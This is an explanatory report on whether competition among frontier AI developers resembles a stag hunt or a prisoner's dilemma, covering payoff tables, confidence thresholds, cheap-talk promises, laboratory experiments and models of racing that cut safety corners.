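# Is competition among frontier AI developers a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

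## How does a stag hunt differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on the choices of others. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two of its simplest models. In both, two players would do better by cooperating but may fail to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, whereas in a stag hunt, a player who expects cooperation wants to cooperate too. Cooperation fails in a stag hunt only when the players doubt each other. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have used these games to study saving, arms control and the origins of social rules. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied them to competition among frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable.

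### Two companies and two choices

Suppose that there are only two frontier developers, A and B, and that each must choose without knowing what the other will do. A company can race, which means developing at full speed, or hold back, which means slowing or stopping for the sake of safety. A payoff is a number for how much a company values an outcome, all things considered: revenue, reputation, and the chance that the technology does serious harm. Seen from one company's side, there are four payoffs:

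- T (for "temptation"): it races while the rival holds back.
- R ("reward"): both hold back.
- P ("punishment"): both race.
- S ("sucker's payoff"): it holds back while the rival races.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a table of this kind to describe the position of AI companies. It also lists what such a table leaves out: companies can hold back to varying degrees, a company may neglect safety without deciding to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. The two-choice version is still the place to start because the difference between the games is easiest to see there.

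The payoffs below are from Skyrms's *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2007), with the moves renamed. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

**Prisoner's dilemma** (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1)

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Stag hunt** (T = 2, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1)

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
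| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best response to a choice by B is the option that gives A the highest payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is A's best response whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

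A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which both companies race. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium because either company could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by starting to race.

The stag hunt table is the same as the prisoner's dilemma table except that T is 2 instead of 4. A now does better by holding back if B holds back (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (2 against 1). Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both companies hold back and one in which both race. Both companies prefer the equilibrium in which they hold back, but once they reach either one, neither gains by switching on its own.

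A prisoner's dilemma is any game with T > R > P > S. A stag hunt is any game with R > P > S and R > T. In a stag hunt, T may be greater than, less than or equal to P.

The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, distinguished the two games by the reasons players have to defect. A prisoner's dilemma contains both offensive and defensive reasons. The offensive reason is the temptation to gain by racing against a rival who holds back, T − R. The defensive reason is to avoid the loss from being the only one to hold back, P − S. A stag hunt contains only the defensive reason, so A's case for racing rests on not trusting B to hold back, and a guarantee that B will do so would remove it. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would race even with that guarantee, because it would get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back.

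Small changes in the payoffs produce two other games, harmony and deadlock. In harmony, holding back is better whatever the rival does (R > T and S > P). Skyrms calls this game "Prisoner's Delight". His version has the payoffs of the stag hunt table except that P is 0, and he turns it into the stag hunt by raising P to 2. In deadlock, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both companies also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither would want an agreement to hold back. Swapping R and P in the prisoner's dilemma table produces a deadlock. Two companies seen racing could be in a deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma, or a stag hunt that has settled on its worse equilibrium, so their behaviour alone doesn't show which game they are playing.

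Skyrms illustrates three of these games with two men in a rowboat. In harmony, they sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. Each would row even if the other did not. In a stag hunt, they sit side by side with one oar each, so a man rowing alone sends the boat in circles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each has a pair of oars again, but there is no dinner and both men are very tired. They would still like to get across, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does.

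### How much trust a stag hunt needs

In a stag hunt the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. Call that probability, as A judges it, p. A's expected payoffs are then:

- from holding back: pR + (1 − p)S
- from racing: pT + (1 − p)P

Holding back is better when p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, the lowest probability of restraint by the rival at which restraint is A's better choice:

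**threshold = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))**

At exactly this probability, A is indifferent between racing and holding back. A loses R − T by racing when its rival holds back, and P − S by holding back when its rival races. The threshold is the loss from misplaced trust, P − S, as a share of the two losses combined. A prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because R − T is negative there and racing is better for A at every value of p.

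*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) gives two examples that show how far the threshold can move. In the easy stag hunt, R is 1, P is 0, and T and S are both −1. The threshold is 1 / (2 + 1), or about 33%, so a company should hold back even if it thinks the rival is somewhat more likely to race than not. In the hard stag hunt, S is −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, which raises the threshold to 100 / (2 + 100), or about 98%. Mutual restraint is worth as much as before and is still the best outcome for both companies, but a 2% chance that the rival will race is enough to make racing the better choice.

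An example from Jervis shows the effect of a very low S. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he much prefers venison and trusts his companions.

Raising R also lowers the threshold, as does lowering T or P. Jervis listed these changes for states in 1978, along with anything that directly raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. Askell and colleagues list the same changes for AI companies, with labels such as "low exposure" for a high S and "low advantage" for a low T. They add that any change of payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. For example, raising A's confidence in B from 50% to 99% is enough to make cooperation A's best choice in most stag hunts, but not in a prisoner's dilemma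 played once.

To judge which equilibrium is safer, game theorists typically ask which choice is better for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to hold back or race. They call that choice risk-dominant. Holding back is risk-dominant when the confidence threshold is below one half, which happens when R − T is larger than P − S. Racing is risk-dominant when the threshold is above one half. In the stag hunt table above, the two differences are equal, so neither choice is risk-dominant.

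*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives an example in which the two standards favor different outcomes. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag together yields 4 each, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter will do the same is above the threshold of 3 / (1 + 3), or 75%. Both hunters prefer hunting stag together, but one who thinks his partner equally likely to hunt either animal should hunt hare.

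### Why players miss the outcome they both want

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, doubt that rationality alone leads two players to the equilibrium they both prefer. The usual argument is that the players would agree on that equilibrium if they could talk, and since both know this, they don't need to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson think this comes close to assuming that the pair reasons as a single mind, when the argument should explain what each player does alone. To test intuition, they offer a bet in which a player wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Refusing costs nothing. Both do best if both accept, but accepting has a positive expected gain only if the other person is more than 90% likely to accept. They think many people would hesitate even after talking with the other player.

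Doubt can also grow among hunters who all prefer stag to rabbit. Jervis suggests that a hunter might fear another will abandon the stag because he misunderstands the situation, cannot resist a passing rabbit, or suspects a third hunter of being unreliable. If anyone voices such a suspicion, the others have more reason to expect him to leave. That gives them more reason to leave too, which in turn gives him more reason to go.

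Laboratory results support this worry, but unevenly. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants, who could not communicate before choosing. In two of the 18 versions of the game, nobody was choosing stag by the eighth round. In other versions, there were sessions where everyone came to choose stag, including some in games where hare was risk-dominant.

The same economists then ran their own experiment, in which people played sixteen stag hunts side by side for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. R was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S varied. In the game with the lowest threshold, about 24%, about 97% of participants chose stag in the last round. In the game with the highest threshold, about 91%, 9% did. Between these extremes, the threshold did not reliably predict what any one group would do. In a game with a threshold of about 43%, where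 stag was risk-dominant, the share choosing stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

Dislike of gambling does not seem to explain the failures. The economists repeated the experiment with a payment scheme designed to cancel out attitudes to risk, and by the last round behaviour was no different. People who faced one game at a time chose stag far more often than people who faced sixteen at once, and in one such game they reached high rates of stag despite a threshold of about 62%. The participants were undergraduates playing for a few tens of dollars, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about companies. The general pattern probably applies better, with cooperation getting rarer as the threshold rises and similar groups still sometimes reaching opposite outcomes.

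Skyrms notes that when members of a large population meet at random and copy whichever strategy does best, defection takes over a prisoner's dilemma from any mixed starting point, while a stag hunt can end with everyone hunting stag or everyone hunting hare, depending on the initial mix. When nearly everyone hunts hare, hunting hare is the best strategy.

### Where the model came from

The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men*, written in 1754. Men hunting a deer all know that each must stay at his post, but if a hare passes within reach of one of them, he goes after it without scruple. As Skyrms points out, Rousseau doesn't say how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, or how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays, and modern writers supplied the payoffs. Skyrms also finds the structure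 in David Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where two rowers pull together by convention, "tho' they have never given promises to each other."

Economists often call the stag hunt an assurance game, after Sen (1967), *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*. Sen compared two games with many players while studying how much a society should save for the future. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) describes the first, the "isolation paradox", as a prisoner's dilemma for many people, in which each person does better by not contributing, whatever the others do. In the second, the "assurance problem", each person prefers to contribute if everybody else does. Universal contribution is then an equilibrium, but people need enough confidence in one another to reach it.

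Jervis applied the stag hunt to arms races. Catching the stag stands for mutual disarmament, chasing the rabbit stands for arming, and the worst outcome is to be disarmed while others are armed. In support, he cites a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared three cases, in which Britain builds and Russia does not, Russia builds and Britain does not, or both build, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis remarks that the memo never mentions the case in which neither builds, and that this strongly biased the analysis. In the notation used here, the writer considered T, S and P but left out R. Without R, nobody can tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, because the two games differ only in whether T or R is larger.

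Skyrms did the most to bring the stag hunt into philosophy, first in the 2001 address and then in his book *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2003). He thought philosophers had given the prisoner's dilemma too much attention. He saw adopting or reforming a social contract as more like a stag hunt, because both the old and new arrangements can be stable and the difficulty is the risk of moving from one to the other.

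### Why the label matters for promises

Suppose that B promises to hold back and nobody can enforce the promise. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, A's best response is to race even if A believes B, and B has a reason to break the promise whatever A does. In a stag hunt, A's best response is to hold back if A's confidence in B rises above the threshold, and if B expects A to hold back, B wants to keep its word. Van Damme and Carlsson point out that players in a stag hunt need no binding agreement to reach the best outcome, because that outcome is already an equilibrium. So the same pledge between two AI companies could be worthless if T is above R or sufficient if T is below R, which depends on how dangerous the companies believe the race to be. Whether the pledge is sufficient also depends on whether a rival's confidence can be raised by cheap talk, meaning statements that don't change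 the payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked when made.

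## When can a promise that nobody enforces change what rivals do?

A promise between rivals can change the outcome for both sides if the listener acts on it, even though making the promise has no direct effect on their payoffs. The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think people who dismiss such promises overlook this. If the two sides' interests are close enough, a listener who acts on a lie makes a mistake that also hurts the liar, so even a ruthless speaker has a reason to be honest. How much talk achieves depends on the payoffs, and Farrell and Rabin reject the view of some economists that players who can talk will always reach the best equilibrium open to them.

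### The same promise in two games

Suppose that company B announces, before either company chooses, that it will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by racing whether or not it believes this, so the announcement can't change A's choice. B can work this out, so it expects A to race and does better by racing too. Even if B wrongly thinks it has persuaded A to hold back, B gains by breaking its word, because racing while A holds back (T) is better for B than both holding back (R). A should ignore the announcement, because a company that had planned to race from the start would make it too, since it isn't binding and might persuade a naive rival to hold back.

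Letting the two prisoners talk would not by itself get them out of the dilemma, though textbooks usually put them in separate cells. Farrell and Rabin point out that real prisoners might do better by talking, because one could threaten to kill the other for confessing. If the other prisoner believes the threat, it changes the payoffs, and the two are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the game is the stag hunt with T = 2, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and B's announcement leaves A 90% confident that B will hold back. A expects 2.8 from holding back and 2 from racing, so it holds back. If B expects this, it keeps its promise, because it gets 3 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. But both racing is just as stable. If A ignores the announcement and thinks B will probably race, A races, and B races too if it foresees that. In this game, the announcement helps only if it raises A's confidence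 that B will hold back above 50%.

### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin use an example to explain what makes a statement of intent credible. Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with several good restaurants. As they are about to leave in separate cars, Susan says which restaurant she is going to. She wants Roberto to believe her only if she is really going there, because otherwise she would eat alone. Once she thinks he believes her, she has a reason to go where she said.

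Her statement is therefore both self-committing and self-signalling. A promise is self-committing if its maker wants to keep it once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if its maker wants the listener to believe it only when she means to keep it.

In the two-company games, B's promise to hold back is self-committing if R is above T. It is self-signalling only if T is no higher than P. A company that means to hold back always wants its rival to do the same, since R is above S. A company that means to race gets T if its rival believes the promise and holds back, and P if the rival races, so it also wants to be believed if T is above P.

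In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back fails both tests, because T is the highest of the four payoffs. In a stag hunt, it passes the first test by definition, but passes the second only if T is below P. A company that races would normally want its rival to hold back, so promises between AI developers probably fail the second test even if the game is a stag hunt.

### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a self-committing promise is worthless unless it is also self-signalling. The example below is his, with the moves renamed.

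**Aumann's stag hunt** (T = 8, R = 9, P = 7, S = 0)

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and both companies prefer it. But a company that holds back alone gets 0, so holding back is the better choice only if it is more than 7 / (1 + 7), or 87.5%, confident that the other will too. Suppose that B promises to hold back. If B means it, B gets 9 when A holds back and 0 when A races. If B means to race, it gets 8 when A holds back and 7 when A races. Either way, B wants A to believe the promise, so B would make it whether or not it was sincere. A learns only that B would like A to hold back, which A could already see from the table, and remains as doubtful as before. Aumann concluded that even an agreement by both sides to hold back "conveys no information about what the players will do".

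Bayes' rule shows how much a promise would have to reveal to be useful here. Let p be A's confidence before the promise, a the probability that B makes the promise if it means to hold back, and b the probability that B makes it if it means to race. After hearing the promise, A's confidence is:

**pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)**

If B would make the promise whether or not it was sincere, a and b are equal and A's confidence stays at p. To raise A's confidence from 50% to the 87.5% it needs, a sincere company would have to be seven times as likely to make the promise as an insincere one.

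According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), the argument changed the mind of John Harsanyi, who had worked with Reinhard Selten to develop a leading theory of how players choose between equilibria. Harsanyi gave up the idea that players favor the equilibrium they all prefer and relied on risk dominance alone.

### Replies to Aumann

Farrell discussed the argument in 1988, before Aumann's paper appeared. He thought it compelling if players choose their move before sending their message, but much less clear if they speak first and then decide. If B speaks first, its decision depends on what it expects A to do after hearing the promise. Suppose B thinks that A will believe the promise with probability q and will race otherwise. B then expects 9q from keeping its word and 8q + 7(1 − q) from breaking it, so keeping it is better when q is above 87.5%. The insincere promiser in Aumann's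 story is therefore a company that doubts A will believe it but makes the promise anyway, in case A does. If companies expect to be believed, there may be few such promisers, and A would then be justified in believing a promise.

*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes a formal version of Farrell's view. One player suggests what everybody should do, and the others believe the suggestion if it would be rational for everyone to follow it. In a stag hunt, the speaker then always gets the stag. But this result assumes that listeners believe such suggestions, which Aumann disputed.

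Game theory alone can't settle whether an unenforced promise will change what rivals do, because there is always an equilibrium in which listeners ignore every message and speakers therefore have no reason to choose their words with care. Farrell and Rabin find this equilibrium absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. In Aumann's stag hunt, where there is a reason to lie, they see the force of his argument but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate.

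In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Baliga and Morris (2002) found a setting in which Aumann's conclusion follows from ordinary equilibrium analysis, with no special assumption about how listeners treat words. Two firms decide whether to invest in a new technology. Investing always costs a firm 90, but it brings in 100 only if both firms invest. Each firm also receives a spillover of x whenever the other invests. In this report's notation, R = 10 + x, T = x, P = 0 and S = −90. For the values of x considered below, this is a stag hunt with a threshold of 90%.

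Baliga and Morris then suppose that only firm 1 knows its own cost. There is a one-in-five chance that this cost is 110, which is too high for firm 1 ever to invest. Firm 2 can therefore be at most 80% confident that firm 1 will invest. Without communication, that is not enough for firm 2 to invest, so firm 1 doesn't invest either.

If x is −1, as might happen when a firm that keeps its old software loses out because a business partner upgrades, a high-cost firm 1 doesn't want firm 2 to invest. It therefore has no reason to promise falsely that it will invest, so firm 2 can believe the promise, and two low-cost firms both invest. If x is 1, a high-cost firm 1 gains from firm 2's investment and makes the same promise as a low-cost firm would. Firm 2 learns nothing from the promise, and nobody invests in any equilibrium, even though investing together would now be worth 11 to each low-cost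 firm instead of 9.

Farrell's point about the order of speaking and deciding doesn't help here, because a high-cost firm stays out whatever it expects. The insincere company in Aumann's example, by contrast, races because it expects disbelief and would hold back if it expected trust. Baliga and Morris prove that messages can't affect the outcome when the listener has only two choices and every type of speaker wants the listener to make the same one. They also give examples in which some communication is still possible, such as one where the listener has three choices and another where each firm is unsure of the other's costs and both can speak.

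### Promises in laboratory stag hunts

Economists have tested these arguments in experiments. Crawford explains that experimenters usually pair participants randomly and anonymously, announce the payoffs to everyone, pay people according to their results, and change partners often enough that nobody can build a relationship.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared play without messages, with a message from one partner, and with simultaneous messages from both. Players who hunted hare earned 800 points whatever their partner did, while those who hunted stag earned 1,000 if their partner did too and nothing otherwise. Because T equals P in this game, a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading a partner. Without messages, no pair hunted stag together in the last 11 of 22 rounds. About half did with one-way messages, and about nine in ten did with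 two-way messages. In a second kind of game, which had an additional cooperative strategy, one-way messages increased play of the best equilibrium, but two-way messages didn't always reduce coordination failures.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument by changing two payoffs. Each of 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester played one game for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. Some played the game that Cooper and colleagues had used. Others played a version with T = 900 and P = 700, in which a hare hunter earns 200 more if the partner hunts stag than if the partner hunts hare. The threshold is 80% in the original game and 87.5% in the changed one. In half of the sessions, both partners first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer.

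Without messages, people behaved much the same in both games and mostly settled on hare. With messages, 86% of announcements were for stag in the original game and 81% in the changed one. But when both partners had promised stag, they hunted it together 93% of the time in the original game and only 25% in the changed one.

In the changed game, talk may have slightly reduced earnings. It raised the share of pairs who hunted stag together from 5.5% to 18.5%, but it also raised the share in which only one partner did from 27% to 47%. These frequencies imply average earnings of about 638 points a round with talk and 649 without it, so a promise that convinces only some listeners can leave them worse off than no promise.

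A third game had T = 700, R = 1,000, P = 900 and S = 0. A hare hunter in this game does better if the partner hunts hare too, so a promise to hunt stag passes both tests. Unexpectedly, only 48.5% of announcements were for stag, and most pairs ended up hunting hare. When both players promised stag, they kept the agreement in 18 of 25 cases. Clark and colleagues suspect that people saw too little to gain from trying for stag, since hunting stag together paid only 100 more than the 900 from hunting hare together.

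Charness got much better results from promises that fail the self-signalling test. His experiment involved 252 people, nearly all students, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In the main part, participants played one of three stag hunts for ten rounds. T was 80, R was 90 and P was 70 in all three, while S was 50, 10 or 0, giving thresholds of about 67%, 86% and 88%. One partner in each pair marked an intended choice on paper, the experimenter passed it to the other partner, and then both chose. About 95% of the messages promised stag, and senders kept about 94% of those promises. Results were nearly identical across the three versions, although the thresholds were quite far apart.

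| Experiment | T, R, P, S | Messages | Both hunt stag, no talk | Both hunt stag, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 800, 1,000, 800, 0 | one-way | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 800, 1,000, 800, 0 | two-way | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, original game | 800, 1,000, 800, 0 | two-way | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, changed game | 900, 1,000, 700, 0 | two-way | 5.5% | 18.5% |
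| Charness, three games | 80, 90, 70, and 50, 10 or 0 | one-way | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, payoffs of the changed game | 900, 1,000, 700, 0 | one-way | not run | 84% |

The last row shows that payoffs can't explain the disagreement. Charness used the same payoffs as Clark and colleagues' changed game but got 84% where they had got 18.5%. He suggests, without settling the question, that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than a single one, that a handwritten promise may be more convincing than one on a screen, or that students in the two cities may have expected different things of each other. Cooper and colleagues, however, found that simultaneous messages worked better than a single one.

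Aumann's claim that talk can't matter is literally false, because talk made people more likely to hunt stag even in Manchester. His warning is harder to dismiss, because in the changed game there, participants who had exchanged promises could expect their partners to hunt stag only about half the time. That was far below the 87.5% needed to make keeping the promise the better choice. In Barcelona, a listener could expect a promiser to hunt stag about 94% of the time, which was above the threshold in all three games, so trust was the better choice. In each city, people were right to treat promises as those around them did, much as hunting stag is the better choice only when others are likely to do it too.

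Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In one version, with S = 10, the sender had to record a choice before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. Senders still promised stag 82% of the time, but both partners hunted it in only 38% of cases. Of the six groups of six people, two came to hunt stag almost always, two hare almost always, and two remained mixed. The results differed significantly from those with the usual order but, on the most cautious statistical test, not from play without messages. Equilibrium theory gives no obvious reason for the order to matter so much. Charness suggests that speaking after deciding draws attention to the sender's motive for lying.

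### Why would anyone believe such a promise?

Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, explain why talk works by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead and prefer to tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing. In their model, the simplest player chooses at random and announces the choice honestly. A player who thinks one step further expects others to do this, and so believes them and answers a promise of stag by hunting stag. A player who thinks two steps ahead expects to be believed, and can therefore get the best payoff of 9 in Aumann's game by promising stag and keeping the promise. Players in this model can thus coordinate without solving the problem of sincerity that Aumann raised.

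On this account, talk also reassures a listener that the speaker understands the game. Ellingsen and Östling give an example in which one player can gain 1 by relying on a partner but will lose 10 if the partner makes a foolish choice, which the partner never has any reason to make. Ellingsen and Östling think many people would still hesitate, and that a simple statement of intent would help. Standard theory rules this out because it assumes that each player is certain the other is rational.

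The model predicts that two-way messages will work better than one-way messages in Aumann's game unless more than two thirds of the players think only one step ahead. Cooper and colleagues found that two-way messages did work better. But Ellingsen and Östling report a stag hunt experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton in which pairs reached the better equilibrium 52% of the time with one-way messages and 34% with two-way messages.

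### Promises also work in prisoner's dilemmas

Promises that nobody enforces can increase cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, although theory predicts that they won't. For *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) ran thirteen 20-person sessions at the University of Pittsburgh. Participants played several games for ten rounds each, changing partners every round. In the sessions with talk, one randomly chosen partner could state an intended choice from the second round onwards. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 80, R = 70, P = 40 and S = 10, participants cooperated 22% of the time without talk and 40% with it. In a stag hunt with R = 70, T and P both 55, and S = 10, they cooperated 61% of the time without talk and 84% with it. Earlier experiments had also found that talk increases cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas, contributions to a common fund, and collusion between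 sellers in laboratory markets.

Charness also included a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people kept their promises simply because they had written them down. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only about one promise in ten, and only 10% of all choices were cooperative. He ran no version without messages, so his result can't show whether talk had a small effect.

The payoffs may help explain the difference from Pittsburgh. Charness set T at 120, R at 90, P at 70 and S at 10, so exploiting a cooperative partner gained 30 points, while mutual cooperation was worth only 20 more than mutual defection. In Pittsburgh, exploiting a cooperative partner gained only 10 points, and mutual cooperation was worth 30 more than mutual defection.

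Farrell and Rabin suggest that a prisoner's dilemma played for moderate stakes is really a coordination game. People behave as if mutual cooperation gives them satisfaction that the money payoffs leave out, enough to make them want to cooperate if the other person does. If that satisfaction were worth more than 10 points to a player in the Pittsburgh game, or more than 30 in the Barcelona game, the player would be in a stag hunt. A promise can then give the player confidence that the other will cooperate.

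People may also dislike breaking their word. Suppose doing so feels as bad as losing c points. For someone who has promised to cooperate, this lowers both T and P by c. Keeping the promise is then better against a cooperative partner if c exceeds T − R, and against an uncooperative one if c exceeds P − S. In Barcelona these differences were 30 and 60 pesetas, or about 20 and 40 US cents at the exchange rate Charness gives. Most promisers broke their word for sums of that size. To separate a concern for honesty from other effects of talk, Clark and colleagues propose replacing "I intend to choose" with "I want you to choose", which expresses the same wish without making a promise.

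Ellingsen and Östling's model explains less about prisoner's dilemmas than about stag hunts. Its players prefer the truth only when a lie gains nothing, and anyone who thinks at least one step ahead defects in a prisoner's dilemma and says so beforehand. The model therefore doesn't explain the extra cooperation in Pittsburgh or the many false promises in Barcelona.

### From students to companies

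Larger stakes affect the two games differently. Multiplying every payoff in a stag hunt by a billion doesn't change how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate, because that threshold is a ratio of losses. A company that would gain most from mutual restraint therefore has the same kind of reason to keep a believed promise as a student playing for a few dollars. In a prisoner's dilemma, larger stakes raise the temptation to cheat, while a person's discomfort at breaking a promise, or pleasure in returning a favor, presumably grows much less. Students' cooperation when cheating would gain them a few cents is therefore weak evidence of how executives would act with billions at stake.

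Laboratory experiments remove some things that could make a company's promise more credible. Crawford notes that experimenters avoid face-to-face contact and hide players' identities from each other to keep other motives out. Companies know who their rivals are, and their executives can meet. Charness thinks that concern for reputation may help people coordinate outside the laboratory, and that breaking a promise made in person may feel like a worse violation than breaking one sent by computer.

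Farrell and Rabin consider two competing firms, one of which proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each firm gains when the other cuts output, whatever it plans to do itself, so the proposal isn't self-signalling. Antitrust law nevertheless disapproves of competitors' talk about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. However, such firms meet repeatedly and can punish a broken promise later, which players in a one-shot game can't.

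The participants in these experiments also had practice that companies may lack, because they played ten or more rounds and could learn how far to trust the people around them. Ellingsen and Östling caution that most of the evidence therefore reveals little about how people behave in a game they have never played before, and companies may decide whether to slow down only once or a few times. Companies may also have decided before they speak. A company that promises restraint after it has paid for the computers it needs for its next model resembles the senders in the version of Charness's experiment where the choice came first, and promises worked much less well in that version.

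Players in a laboratory stag hunt know they are in one because the experimenter announces the payoffs. A company can't see its rival's payoffs and may suspect that the rival would race no matter what the company did. In Baliga and Morris's example, a one-in-five chance of facing a firm that would never cooperate was enough to make honest promises from the other firms useless.

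## Why is the AI race usually called a prisoner's dilemma?

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma think that a frontier developer does better by racing whatever its rivals do. If its rivals hold back, it gains a lead by racing. If they race, it loses ground by holding back and barely makes the world safer. Each company would then have reason to break a promise to slow down, just as each prisoner has reason to break a promise to stay silent, and only a rule that binds every company would make them all slow down.

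### The case for the dilemma

A lead can bring lasting advantages. Askell and colleagues note that the first company to develop a technology can keep its methods secret or patent them, win customers who later find it costly to switch, and secure hardware, data and talent before they become scarce. In AI, a lead may also grow, because AI models help with AI research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyzes a scenario in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with half of the improvement coming in the last three months. A company a few months ahead near the end could therefore have far more capable AI than its rivals.

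The prize may also be more than commercial. Many of the companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all kinds of work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests treating the competitors as rational actors who believe that winning the race means deciding the fate of humanity.

Everyone benefits when a company is cautious, but only that company bears the burden. Each company also gains from arriving sooner while bearing only part of the danger that its speed adds, which Gan calls the "hazard externality." Tan (2025) concludes in *The Suicide Region* that such a race stops only if the racers themselves bear the losses from ruin. One company's restraint also achieves little. In Gan's calculations, when one of three companies adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the other two slow only part of the way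 to that pace.

A company might race even when it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, who helped develop one of the models described below, argues that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate" and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). On this account, an executive can sincerely warn about AI and still build it as fast as possible.

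Companies in other industries also want to be first, and most don't abandon safety. Askell and colleagues compare AI with pharmaceuticals and think the most likely difference is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction within AI. Competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident, because more reliable products sell better, but they have less reason to study rare catastrophes. The paper cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

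### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this argument an early mathematical form. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

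A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, is 0 if the team doesn't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, and that all n teams choose the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

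**s = μ / (en)**

If μ is at least e × n, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%.

The two-team example has the main features of a prisoner's dilemma. Each team would get a payoff of 0.5 if both were completely safe, but gets 0.25 in equilibrium. Complete safety is unstable because a team facing a completely safe rival can raise its payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its own safety to about 0.8. The rival then has a reason to cut too, and this continues until both teams' safety falls to 0.5.

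Here the teams are tempted to cut corners only slightly. If they could choose only between complete safety and a level of 0.5, T would be about 0.44, R 0.5, P 0.25 and S 0.125. That is a stag hunt, because a team that made such a large cut alone would lose more from the added danger than it gained from a better chance of winning. Two companies might therefore keep a promise not to abandon safety altogether, but still reduce safety a little at a time.

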